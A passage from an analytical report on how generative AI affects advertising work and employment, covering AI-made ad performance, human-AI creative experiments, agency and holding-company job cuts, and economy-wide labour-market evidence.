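It is harder to tell whether the ads caused the sales. If 1,000 people buy boots after seeing an ad and 900 would have bought them anyway, the ad sold 100 pairs, but a platform's dashboard may credit it with all 1,000. Analysts can check by withholding the ad from a random group and comparing sales. This work is also becoming more automated. In March the ad-software company Smartly signed a letter of intent to buy INCRMNTAL, whose software continuously estimates the extra sales from advertising. People still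 have to decide whether to trust the estimates and how to act on them.

### Whether AI-made ads work as well

Advertisers choose when to use AI, so a simple comparison of clicks can mislead, as simple comparisons did for firms that bought Copilot. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing AI-made and human-made images that the same advertiser launched on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product. The data cover 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers on Taboola, which places ads on news sites and gave advertisers a free image generator in July 2023. People clicked on 0.76% of the AI-made ads they saw and 0.65% of the others, but the difference disappeared when ads were compared within the same campaign.

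The result depended on whether the image looked like AI. Five people rated each image, giving a score s from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-made). Compared with a human-made image that looked equally artificial, using AI changed the log-odds of a click by

0.287 − 0.518 × s

The odds of a click were about 33% higher for an AI image that everybody took for human work. This advantage disappeared when the image's score for looking AI-made reached about 0.55, just past "not sure". Raters thought 41% of the AI images and 25% of the human ones were likely or definitely AI-made. The AI images came from Stable Diffusion 2, an old model, and images from newer models should pass as human work more often. However, Exner and colleagues found no significant effect on purchases, which matter more to an advertiser than clicks.

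NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises experiments by Lee, Todri and colleagues, in which ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. Using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant gain. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, consumers found the modified images less realistic because the model had to work around an existing design. In this case automating the work did better than using AI to complement the expert, which is bad news for designers who expect to keep their jobs by using AI as an assistant. Clicks fell by 31.5% when people were told that AI had made the ad. If the two effects multiply, a labelled AI ad would get about 18% fewer clicks than an expert's.

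Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura tested AI-generated backgrounds in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) gives average click rates of 0.98% for images from an AI system that learned from live results, 0.78% for those from an AI system that optimised only for looks, and 0.65% for a professional designer's. People checked the first system's images against the brand's standards. Eighteen months later, without retraining, that system got 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign, so its lead over human designs had shrunk from about 50% to 4%. One company and one designer are weak evidence about designers in general, but the later test suggests that a single win overstates the lasting advantage.

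### What happens when people make ads with AI

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on advertising work itself. Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 Americans online and randomly paired each with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit ads. Separate raters scored the ads on a seven-point scale, and Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of them on the social network X, where they were shown 4.9 million times.

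| Outcome | Two people | One person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Rating of the text | Baseline | 0.32 points higher |
| Rating of the images | Baseline | 0.14 points lower |
| Clicks on X | Baseline | No detectable difference |

At these rates, making 100 ads would take about 26 people working in pairs, or 17 people each working with AI. This doesn't show that AI can replace a third of the staff, because the experiment didn't test people working alone without AI. Pairs have to agree on each ad, so a person working alone might have made nearly as many as a person with AI.

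People who worked with AI also produced ads that were more alike. They edited the text directly 73% less often and spent more of their time giving instructions. Better text brought more clicks, but Ju and Aral estimate that it raised the AI teams' click rate by only about 1%. The models date from 2024, so the finding that they were weak at images is probably out of date.

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), a follow-up, reports that instructions about the agent's personality changed the quality of the ads. Extraverted people paired with a conscientious agent made the worst ads, 0.39 standard deviations lower in quality. The follow-up analyses the same 1,258 people and 7,266 ads as the AI half of the first experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm that AI helps.

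None of these experiments compared junior and senior agency staff. Ju and Aral studied members of the public, though they cite earlier research in which less skilled workers gained most from AI at writing and customer support. On Taboola, smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI images than large ones. Advertisers that make their money by buying cheap traffic and reselling it did worse with AI images, having already refined their own ads. The gains therefore seem to go mainly to novices, many of them small businesses making their own ads. If AI helps these businesses more than it helps agencies, they have less reason to hire an agency.

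### Unpaid savings and unproven returns

Most US agencies use generative AI, but it is less clear whether they profit from it. MediaPost's *4As, Forrester* reports a survey by Forrester and the 4As, the agencies' trade body, in which 87% of agencies used generative AI and 50% used AI agents for marketing work. Their main aim was to work faster and more cheaply, and 81% used generative AI to make staff more productive. In *The Cost Of AI Productivity Is Less Creativity*, Forrester argues that agencies and their clients should weigh these short-term savings against the long-term value of effective, creative work.

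Forrester's *The AI Cost Center Crisis* reports that some agencies have cut production costs by 40% to 50% but cannot charge for the improvement. Suppose an agency bills the boot maker for 100 hours at $100 an hour, and AI cuts the job to 55 hours. The bill falls from $10,000 to $5,500, and the agency also has to pay for the AI. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, so heavier use costs more. Campaign Asia's *Has adland's AI investment paid off?* describes rising token costs and a "proof problem" after two years of investment by the holding companies.

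Forrester calls this a productivity paradox. It argues that adding agents to a badly organised process only automates its inefficiencies, and that agencies should reorganise so that people set the strategy and agents carry it out. Forrester sells marketers advice on this kind of reorganisation, and urges marketing chiefs to change course in *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026). Still, its diagnosis fits the other evidence. AI-written briefs take longer to read, and Ju and Aral's participants made more ads per person but not better ones. Software developers likewise wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software. The paradox doesn't protect jobs, though, because an agency can cut staff even if its ads sell no more than before.

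### The roles most affected

The experiments cover only the making of ads, so the ranking below is also based on what the buying and reporting tools can do. It is a judgement about tasks, not a forecast of job losses.

| Role | Work that software now does | Work that people still do | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media buyer | Bids, placements and audiences on the big platforms | Dividing money between platforms, checking automated settings | Largest |
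| Designer | New images, resizing, versions of a video | Choosing the idea, protecting the brand, showing the product correctly | Large, mostly in production work |
| Copywriter | First drafts, headlines, variations | Choosing the idea, editing, checking claims | Large, mostly in routine text |
| Analyst | Regular reports | Working out whether ads caused sales | Moderate |
| Account manager | Drafts of briefs and documents | Finding out what the client wants, taking the blame | Smallest |

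Graphic designers are probably more exposed than their middling rank in Microsoft's 2024 data suggests, because image tools have improved so much since. Copywriters' exposure is harder to judge. Forrester's earlier *Advertising Agencies In The US Will Automate 7.5% Of Jobs By 2030* predicted that writers and editors would use AI heavily but be hard to automate, because originality protects a job. The AI teams' ads were similar to one another, which supports that prediction for the best writers but is less reassuring for juniors who mostly write variations of a headline.

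Account managers have the safest tasks, but their jobs may not be the safest because they depend on clients needing an agency. The boot maker wouldn't need one if it put its whole $50,000 through Advantage+.

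## Job losses at advertising agencies and ad-technology firms

US advertising has lost only a small share of its jobs so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 478,200 jobs in advertising, public relations and related services in October 2026, 2,900 (0.6%) fewer than a year earlier. Total US payrolls grew by a little over half a per cent over the same year, according to the Bureau's *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. The decline in advertising jobs seems to have paused. EMARKETER's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026) reported a 1.4% loss between August 2025 and August 2026, from 482,900 jobs to 476,000. The Bureau has since revised the August figure up to 476,700, and the industry added 1,500 jobs over the next two months.

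Employment in advertising did worse than in professional, scientific and technical services as a whole, where it rose by 1.2% in the year to October, but better than in computer systems design, where it fell by 1.1%. Employment in specialised design services, which include independent graphic design studios, grew by 2.7%. That would be unlikely if image generators were eliminating designers' jobs on a large scale, although the category also covers interior and industrial design.

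Older figures make the decline look much steeper because the Bureau revises these counts once a year against fuller records. It first put October 2025 at 492,600 jobs and now puts it at 481,100, a reduction about four times as large as the industry's job loss over the following year. MultiCultClassics' *Strongest Job Growth In More Than A Year* (2025), a blog post quoting the trade magazine Ad Age, gives 494,800 jobs for November 2025, which would imply a loss of 16,600 by October 2026.

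The count covers people on the payrolls of agencies and similar firms. It leaves out marketing staff at advertisers, so it falls when a client takes work in-house. It also leaves out most people who work for the platforms.

### Creative agencies and young staff in Britain

The British figures are smaller but more detailed. The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), a trade body, takes a census of its member agencies every year. The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out* reports the September 2025 count. Some of the 2024 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes.

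| IPA member agencies | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative and other non-media agencies | 14,775 | 12,659 | −14.3% |
| Media agencies | 12,012 | 12,304 | +2.4% |
| All staff | 26,787 | 24,963 | −6.8% |
| Staff aged 25 or under | about 3,630 | 2,936 | −19.2% |
| Older staff | about 23,150 | 22,027 | −4.9% |
| Open vacancies | about 1,150 | 680 | −40.8% |

The 14.3% fall applies only to creative and other non-media agencies. The journalist and consultant Oakes, in *An ‘exodus’ in advertising?*, points out that the Guardian gave "more than 14%" as the fall for all UK agencies, alongside the correct total of 24,963. The actual fall across all agencies, 6.8%, is still large. The industry has had only three comparable contractions since the 1980s, after the recession of the early 1990s, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

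People aged 25 or under made up about 14% of staff in 2024 and about 38% of the net loss of jobs. Their share of the workforce is now 11.8%, down from 17.4% three years earlier. 43.4% of agencies employ graduate trainees or apprentices, down from 56% in 2024.

In the census, 8% of agencies said they had cut staff in the past year as a "direct result" of AI. If those agencies were of average size and each cut a tenth of its staff, AI would account for 0.8 percentage points of the 6.8% fall in staff numbers. To account for all of it, they would have had to cut 85% of their staff. The estimate is rough, because the 8% may include some of the largest agencies, and an agency that leaves a junior post empty may not count that as a cut. A further question covered the next year, and 24% of agencies said AI would reduce their workforce. The share was 30% among creative and other non-media agencies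 and 10% among media agencies.

The growth of media agencies is surprising, because software has taken over more of the media buyer's job than of the copywriter's or designer's. One reason may be that much of that automation happened years ago. Another may be that media and creative agencies earn money differently. Many media agencies now buy ad space themselves and resell it to clients at a margin, a practice called principal media. In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester expected it to make up nearly 33% of agency billings in 2026. The margin doesn't depend on staff hours, so a media agency keeps the benefit when it saves time, whereas a creative agency that bills by the hour loses revenue.

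Media agencies advertised 34.7% fewer vacancies than a year earlier, even though their headcount was growing and few of them expected AI to cause job losses. This suggests that hiring slumped partly for reasons other than AI, which presumably also affected creative agencies, whose vacancies fell by 47.2%.

### Growth and cuts at the holding companies

All five large holding companies describe AI as central to their strategy, but their headcounts have moved in different directions. The table draws mainly on *The AI knife shrinking advertising jobs* (Pash, 2026), which compares their 2025 results. Organic growth excludes acquisitions and disposals, but each company defines it a little differently, so the growth figures are only roughly comparable.

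| Group | Staff, end of 2025 | Change in 2025 | Organic growth | What the company says AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicis | 114,000 | +4.8% | +5.9% (fourth quarter of 2025) | Drives growth and profit margins |
| Havas | 22,600 | None; −1.2% without acquisitions | +3.1% (2025) | Lets revenue grow with the same staff |
| Omnicom, with Interpublic | 120,000 | −6.4% | +5.8% (January to September 2026) | Improves service and internal operations |
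| WPP | 99,000 | −8% | −3.6% (2025) | Underpins the plan to return to growth |
| Dentsu | Not comparable | 3,400 cuts planned, 2,100 made by early 2026 | Shrinking | Standardises and automates internal work |

Publicis hired about 5,100 people in 2025, although Pash considers it the only group with a mature AI operation. This suggests that AI's main effect is not to let agencies do the same work with fewer people. Omnicom is growing but cutting more jobs than any of its rivals, which suggests that falling demand doesn't explain the cuts either. *Same AI, Different Outcomes at the Agency Holding Companies* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's brief compiled with the help of Anthropic's Claude, finds that the five groups use AI in the same parts of the business. Brinsa found no source that separates AI's effect on headcount from everything else the companies did.

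Growth in revenue per employee is a slightly better guide to AI's effect than headcount. Havas calculates that its productivity rose by about 4.3% in 2025, since its revenue grew by 3.1% while its staff, excluding acquisitions, shrank by 1.2%. WPP's like-for-like revenue fell by 3.6% and its headcount by about 8%, so its revenue per employee was roughly 5% higher by the end of the year. At Publicis, revenue and staff both grew by 5% to 6%, and revenue per employee rose by only about 1%. Some of its new staff may have arrived through acquisitions, so this figure may understate its gain. Even so, Publicis, the group with the most advanced AI, seems to have had the smallest rise in revenue per employee, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were replacing staff.

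Some job losses at one advertising group are offset by hiring at another. Publicis says it is taking market share from its rivals, and WPP has been losing clients. When a client moves its account from WPP to Publicis, WPP needs fewer people and Publicis needs more. AI may have had nothing to do with the move, or Publicis may have won the account because its AI was better. Its chief executive, Arthur Sadoun, says that AI is "not a headwind for Publicis", though he was speaking to investors.

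AI can also reduce work at firms outside the holding companies. Yannick Bolloré, who runs Havas, says AI has cut the cost of producing videos by 10% to 50%, and that Havas loses nothing because it used to pay outside companies to make them. If he is right, some of the people losing work are at production companies, which comparisons of agency groups' headcounts leave out. WPP has also reduced its use of freelancers.

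### Where Omnicom's 23,000 jobs went

Omnicom bought Interpublic (IPG), another American holding company, in November 2025. The two employed 128,200 people at the end of 2024 and 120,000 a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Omnicom and IPG cut 8,200 roles pre-merger*. The target for the end of 2026 is 105,000, which would be a fall of about 23,200, or 18%, in two years. In October John Wren, Omnicom's chief executive, said that most of the planned changes were complete, according to the Russian trade site Sostav.

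| Part of the reduction | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Agencies that the group sold, closed or left | about 10,000 |
| Redundancies announced in December 2025 | about 4,000 |
| Interpublic's losses from January to September 2025 | 3,200 |
| Remainder | about 6,000 |

The first two figures come from Axios' *Omnicom to lay off 4,000 after IPG deal* (2025). The categories may overlap because Interpublic was already selling agencies in 2025. If they do, the remainder is larger.

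Disposals account for the largest part of Omnicom's headcount reduction, but many of them aren't job losses, because when Omnicom sells an agency, the staff normally go with it to the new owner. They are still counted in the national figures, which helps explain how the world's largest advertising group can shrink by 18% while US advertising employment barely changes. Campaign India's *Omnicom must show new structure is about more than cutting its way* gives the digital agency R/GA as one example. Omnicom had completed close to 60% of its planned sales by the end of July 2026, according to AdNews' *Omnicom advanced in asset sales as it integrates IPG* (2026).

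Interpublic lost 3,200 jobs after losing several big accounts, according to Campaign Asia's *Omnicom and IPG jointly cut headcount by 8,200 in 2025*. Omnicom has since lost PepsiCo, one of its largest clients, according to MediaPost's *Omnicom CFO* (2026).

The 4,000 redundancies are mostly what one would expect from a merger. Omnicom closed three agency networks, DDB, FCB and MullenLowe, and folded them into others, and the merged company needs only one finance department. Phil Angelastro, the chief financial officer, said in September that the staff changes had not affected people who deal directly with clients, according to Economía Digital's *Omnicom prevé cerrar este año con 15.000 empleados menos* (2026). He has an obvious reason to reassure clients, but if he is right, the cuts fell mostly on managers and back-office staff, not on the copywriters and designers whose work AI can do.

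AI could account for part of the remaining 6,000, and perhaps some of the redundancies. In February, Omnicom (2026) doubled its target for merger savings to $1.5 billion, including $1 billion from staff costs. Pash links the staff savings to automation and offshoring, but the company hasn't said how much will come from each. Total headcount can also understate American job losses, because it doesn't change when a job moves from New York to a cheaper city abroad. Some reports date the last 15,000 reductions to mid-2028, but that is the deadline for the savings, according to Campaign Asia's *Omnicom to axe and relocate more jobs*.

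Omnicom's growth rate and headcount are not directly comparable, because the growth rate covers only the "core" businesses it is keeping, while the headcount includes those it is selling, many of them in small, slow-growing markets. If all 10,000 jobs in the businesses being sold left in 2026, the continuing business would have shrunk from 110,000 people to 105,000, or by 4.5%, while its revenue grew by about 6%. Some of those jobs left earlier, so the continuing business has probably lost more than 4.5%. Either way, Omnicom's revenue per employee has risen. Possible reasons include AI, the removal of duplicate jobs, and reselling ad space, which brings in revenue without needing many people.

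### WPP and Dentsu

WPP had 108,000 employees at the end of 2024 and 99,000 a year later. It plans to cut a further number of jobs in the mid-to-high hundreds by the end of 2026, according to AdNews' *‘Hundreds’ more jobs to go at WPP* (2026), citing Ad Age. When Cindy Rose became chief executive in September 2025, WPP was losing clients, its revenue was falling and its share price was weak. She plans to cut costs by £500 million, merge back-office functions and return to growth during 2027.

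WPP also spent more than £300 million on its AI platform in 2025 and has promised to protect that budget while it cuts elsewhere. AI can lead to job losses this way even if it replaces nobody's work, because a shrinking company that protects its technology spending has to save more on staff. If each employee cost £60,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, £300 million would pay for 5,000 people, more than half the number of the 9,000 jobs lost. This isn't an estimate of the job losses caused by the AI budget, since WPP would have spent some of the money on technology anyway.

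Dentsu is making most of its cuts outside Japan. Its Japanese business is profitable, but the company has written down the value of its international operations by billions of dollars and replaced its chief executive. Automation is one of the main themes of the 750 internal projects in its restructuring plan. Given losses that large, Dentsu would probably have cut thousands of jobs even without AI.

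### The Trade Desk's 15% cut

The Trade Desk, whose software buys online ad space for advertisers and agencies, made the largest recent cut in ad technology. On 3 September 2026 its chief executive, Jeff Green, told staff that about 15% of them would leave the next day. EMARKETER's *The Trade Desk cuts headcount by 15% as walled gardens close in* puts the cut at about 576 people, based on the 3,843 employees the company had at the end of 2025. The company had added nearly 1,000 people that year.

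Green said he was cutting jobs to improve focus. He wanted smaller teams, and money to reinvest in the company's next phase of growth. He stressed that the company had about $1.5 billion in cash and no debt, according to PPC Land (2026), which quotes the email at length. He didn't say which jobs were going, so outsiders can't tell whether AI could do them.

The company's sales offer a simpler explanation for the job cuts. Revenue grew by 18% in 2025 but by only 3% in the second quarter of 2026, to $715 million. In August the company forecast third-quarter revenue of at least $650 million, about 12% less than a year earlier. Keeping revenue per employee constant would mean cutting about 12% of staff, which would account for all but about three percentage points of the 15% cut.

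The Trade Desk had several problems at once. StreamTV Insider's *The Trade Desk lays off more than 500 employees* (2026) reports that makers of packaged goods and cars, which supply about a quarter of the spending on its platform, were worried about tariffs and inflation. Most of the company's senior managers had left since the start of the year. Publicis told clients in March to stop using the platform after an audit, and the two companies settled only in June. Above all, The Trade Desk was losing business to Amazon, whose share of measured automated ad buying rose from under 10% to just under 20% in about fifteen months. PPC Land cites reports that Amazon charges 1% to 2% of what advertisers spend, compared with 12% to 15% at The Trade Desk. Green says the comparison is unfair because most rivals hide part of their fee in the price of the ads.

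AI affects The Trade Desk through a competitor's product. EMARKETER cites an estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, have cut traffic to top-ranked publishers' pages by as much as 58%. Fewer readers on independent websites means less ad space for The Trade Desk to buy. EMARKETER also expects US advertisers to spend over $226 billion a year on automated display ads inside large closed platforms by 2030, compared with $52 billion on the open web. A salesperson at The Trade Desk can therefore lose her job because of an AI product that does none of her work, and exposure scores would not predict that loss.

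When advertising spending moves to the platforms, jobs don't necessarily move with it. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, the industry group that includes web search companies employed 184,300 people in October 2026, only 600 more than a year earlier. This is weak evidence, because the group also includes libraries and archives and leaves out some platforms, but it is consistent with platforms being able to sell much more advertising without hiring many more people.

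### Two explanations for the missing juniors

One explanation for the job losses at agencies is that AI is taking over routine creative work and closing off entry-level jobs. A competing explanation is that agencies hired too many people after the pandemic and are now returning to normal staffing, while a wave of mergers makes the correction look worse.

The pattern of job losses supports the explanation that AI is a cause. Software can now do the routine work that junior creative staff used to learn on. The losses in Britain are largest at creative agencies and among young workers, and creative agencies are three times as likely as media agencies to expect more cuts because of AI. In June 2026 the 4As, the US agencies' trade body, published a report with DBC on entry-level hiring. According to MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* (2026), the report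 suggests that agencies have ended the apprenticeship model through which the industry trained its future leaders. That would do serious long-term harm, because an agency that hires no juniors now will have few experienced people to promote in ten years. But the end of the model would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

Oakes sees the job losses as a cyclical correction. IPA agencies grew by 19% in 2022, and their 2025 headcount was almost exactly the same as before Covid. He adds that downturns always hit young people first. Digiday's *The state of the marketing agency sector* (2026) agrees that agencies staffed up during the pandemic years and are now cutting back, but it attributes at least some of the cuts to AI. It also points to clients that have taken work in-house, some of which now employ their own media traders. Oakes notes that small independent agencies are growing, and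 many of them aren't IPA members, so some of the missing jobs may be at firms the census doesn't cover.

Young people's share fell from 17.4% to 11.8%, but the first figure dates from the middle of a hiring boom, so the fall probably exaggerates any lasting change. The end of the boom would shrink the youngest group even without layoffs, because people who joined at 23 in 2022 had turned 26 by 2025 and fewer recruits followed them.

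Mergers explain less of the British figures than Oakes suggests. He cites Omnicom's 4,000 redundancies, but the census counted staff in September 2025, before Omnicom announced those cuts in December, so they will show up in the 2026 census. The earlier cuts at Interpublic, Omnicom and WPP fall within the period the census covers, and WPP alone cut 7,000 jobs worldwide in the year to June 2025. Oakes concedes that he doesn't know how many of these were in the UK.

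His account also has trouble explaining why creative agencies lost 14.3% of their staff while media agencies grew, since both faced the same economy and labour market. Perhaps creative agencies had hired more in the boom, or lost more accounts. AI is at least as plausible a reason, and so is the difference in how the two earn money. Clients that pay by the hour were already cutting creative budgets before chatbots were available.

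American job adverts give some support to the view that the slump is temporary. Taligence's *U.S. Marketing Hiring Recovers in Q3 2026* (2026), a press release from a recruitment firm, reports that marketing vacancies were 9.0% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with signs of a rebound in entry-level jobs. AI tools improved greatly over that year, so if they were steadily closing entry-level jobs, those vacancies should have kept falling. However, the figures cover marketing jobs generally, including those at advertisers, so vacancies could rise while agencies continue to shrink. As a recruitment firm, Taligence also benefits from good news about hiring.

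The end of the boom, lost accounts and restructuring probably explain most of the fall in total agency headcount up to late 2025. AI is a more convincing explanation for the losses in junior creative roles than for the total fall, but the evidence for it is based on which workers lost jobs and what agencies expect to happen. The IPA's next census will test those expectations.

### Forrester's forecast and the outcome so far

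Forrester predicted a 15% reduction in agency jobs in 2026, after what it said was an average cut of 8% in 2025. It said AI and automation were accelerating the cuts, and quoted an unnamed holding-company chief executive: "By 2028, we’ll double profits and halve the people." The predicted cut is much steeper than in Forrester's earlier forecast that automation would eliminate 7.5% of US agency jobs by 2030.

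Forrester's figure of an 8% job loss in 2025 looks high for the industry as a whole. Omnicom (including Interpublic), WPP, Publicis and Havas together employed about 367,700 people at the end of 2024 and 355,600 a year later, a fall of 3.3%. Forrester's figure matches WPP's cut and may be an average of only the firms that were cutting jobs. British agencies lost 6.8%, which is closer to Forrester's figure.

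A 15% cut in 2026 would eliminate about 53,000 jobs at those four groups. Omnicom's 15,000 and the further hundreds reported at WPP total under 16,000, or about 4.5% of the groups' staff, and that includes people who keep their jobs at agencies Omnicom has sold. WPP may have made other cuts earlier in the year, but it would need to have lost more than a third of its staff to make up the difference. If Publicis hired in 2026 as it did in 2025, its hiring would reduce the net loss.

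US employment in advertising and public relations was 0.6% lower in October than a year before, which is further still from the forecast fall of 15%. Even Omnicom's planned fall of 12.5%, which includes disposals, is smaller than the forecast.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's forecast for agency jobs | 2026 | −15% |
| Omnicom, including disposals | 2026 (planned) | −12.5% |
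| Four large holding companies | 2026 (announced cuts only) | about −4.5% |
| US advertising, PR and related services | October 2025 to October 2026 | −0.6% |

Forrester would have a better case if it had forecast the direction of employment at large groups. Three of the five are shrinking, and Havas plans to grow for five years without adding staff, which means forgoing hiring on a large scale. If its revenue keeps growing at 3.1% a year, Havas will do about 16% more business with the same number of people by the end of that period.

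### A comparison that would isolate AI

Oakes asks anyone who blames AI to show a campaign where it replaced people, or a clear break in the trend. A break in the trend would be weak evidence of AI's effect, because AI tools, mergers and the end of the hiring boom all arrived within about three years. A better test would copy Raymond and Dillon's study, which used contract-review dates to estimate how GitHub Copilot affected hiring. An agency group could give its AI platform to some offices months before others, in an order unrelated to their prospects, such as the date when each office's old software licence expires. Researchers would then compare junior hiring at early and late offices of the same group, which face the same merger and head office.

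A study of AI's effect on agency jobs would have to compare individual offices or client teams, because there are only five big holding companies. It would need many of them, since Raymond and Dillon's estimate was imprecise even with thousands of firms. Teams whose clients forbid AI in their advertising might serve as a control group, although cautious clients such as banks may also differ from others in other ways.

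The researchers would also have to track individual workers, not just payrolls. A designer who moves from Omnicom to a client's in-house studio, or whose agency gets a new owner, hasn't lost her job. Records that link workers to successive employers, like the Census Bureau data Tucker used to study young workers, could distinguish these designers from those who left the industry.

The types of jobs lost would also help identify the cause. If AI is responsible, offices that adopted it early should first cut hiring of production designers and junior copywriters, with little change for account managers. A merger should mostly remove duplicate managers and back-office staff at every office, regardless of the tools it uses. The end of a hiring boom should reduce junior recruitment in all roles, including those that AI barely affects. The holding companies have the personnel records and software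 logs to check this, but none of them even publishes how it divides its AI savings between profits, reinvestment and lower fees.

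## Whether job losses have spread through the whole economy

Coders and advertising staff together make up only about 4% of US jobs, so AI could eliminate many jobs in both fields with little effect on the national totals. If job losses have spread through the whole economy, workers exposed to AI should be falling behind less exposed workers across all ages and most industries. Otherwise, the national figures should look normal apart from a few weak spots, mostly among the young.

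### Unemployment among exposed workers

Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of US workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. SIEPR calculated these figures from the household survey, ranking workers by an exposure index that Felten and colleagues published in 2021. Mass layoffs of office workers would have raised unemployment more in the most exposed group.

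The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that regularly checks US employment data for signs of AI, found no clear link between AI use and employment in its analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Another place to look is the mix of occupations, which should change unusually fast if AI is pushing people out of office work. A common measure of that change is

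D = ½ Σ_i |s_i,t − s_i,0|

where s_i,0 is occupation i's share of all workers at the start and s_i,t its share later. D is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. If clerks go from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses from 5% to 7%, D is 2%. Brookings reports that the mix has changed since ChatGPT's release at about the same pace as in the years after 1984, when computers spread through offices, and after 1996, when the commercial internet took off. But the mix would stay the same if every firm replaced its junior analysts with senior ones.

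National figures can also miss a real loss in a small group. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the most exposed quintile and AI raises their unemployment rate by three points. The rate for the whole quintile then rises by only 0.24 points, which ordinary differences between industries could easily hide. Looking at the young people separately doesn't solve the problem, because the household survey reaches too few of them. If it reached 500 young workers in that quintile in a given month, and 6% were unemployed, the margin of error would be

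±1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500) = ±2.1 percentage points

A true rise from 6% to 8% would be hard to tell from chance. Pooling several months helps less than it might seem to, because the survey interviews the same households repeatedly.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied unemployment from June to August, when new graduates start looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in those months of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who want a job but don't count as unemployed adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation better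 than the AI explanation.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that among new graduates whose degrees are most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. These results don't necessarily contradict Fairlie and Wu's, which cover recent graduates as a whole. A graduate who hoped to be a financial analyst but now works in a shop earns less but isn't counted as unemployed.

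### 1.5 million missing jobs

The best evidence for broad losses is a count of jobs in a November report, which Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report is by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 (about 2%) since April 2023, to about 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (roughly 3.5%). White-collar employment is now 1.5 million lower than it would be had it kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019.

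The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, and they warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The end of the boom explains less than it seems to, because if firms had only reversed their excess hiring, employment should have returned to its old path, not dropped 4.5% below it.

That argument depends on white-collar employment staying on its old path without AI. If it would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, the path would now be about 470,000 jobs lower, and nearly a third of the gap would disappear. Measuring from April 2023, so soon after the boom, also makes a decline easier to find. The report's evidence from job adverts is mainly of weaker demand for beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year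 to June 2026, while it barely changed across the broader economy.

In the ADP payroll data, by contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide job loss. They classify workers by occupation, so an accountant at a hospital counts as exposed to AI, but may not count as white-collar in data classified by industry. The shortfall of 1.5 million is probably real, but how much of it AI caused is unknown.

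### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

National totals can't separate employers that use AI from those that don't. The best data for doing so come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of pay, hours and occupation up to December of that year. It covers 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, marketing professionals, customer support staff, software developers and teachers. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and Danes had taken up chatbots at a similar rate, so the results may apply to the US.

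Adopters and non-adopters were different long before ChatGPT. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users with similar characteristics, and the whole of that gap predates the technology. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes over time:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

If both groups' pay rises by 5%, the estimated effect is zero, although adopters still earn 9% more. The method assumes the two groups would have followed similar paths without AI. Adopters were on slightly stronger trends before November 2022, and the researchers adjust for that in their main estimates.

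The study found no effect of chatbot use on pay or hours, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours worked at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also did not change relative to other workplaces.

The results for young workers matter most here, because Denmark has the same decline in early-career jobs as the US. Young workers' share of employment in these occupations was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the estimates rule out a loss there of more than about a third of a point. Encouraging chatbot use could therefore account for at most

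0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

which is less than a quarter of the fall.

This comparison would miss a decline that affected all firms equally. If managers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, adopters and non-adopters would look the same. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings. But they surveyed only people with jobs in these occupations, so the answers are weak evidence about applicants who were never hired.

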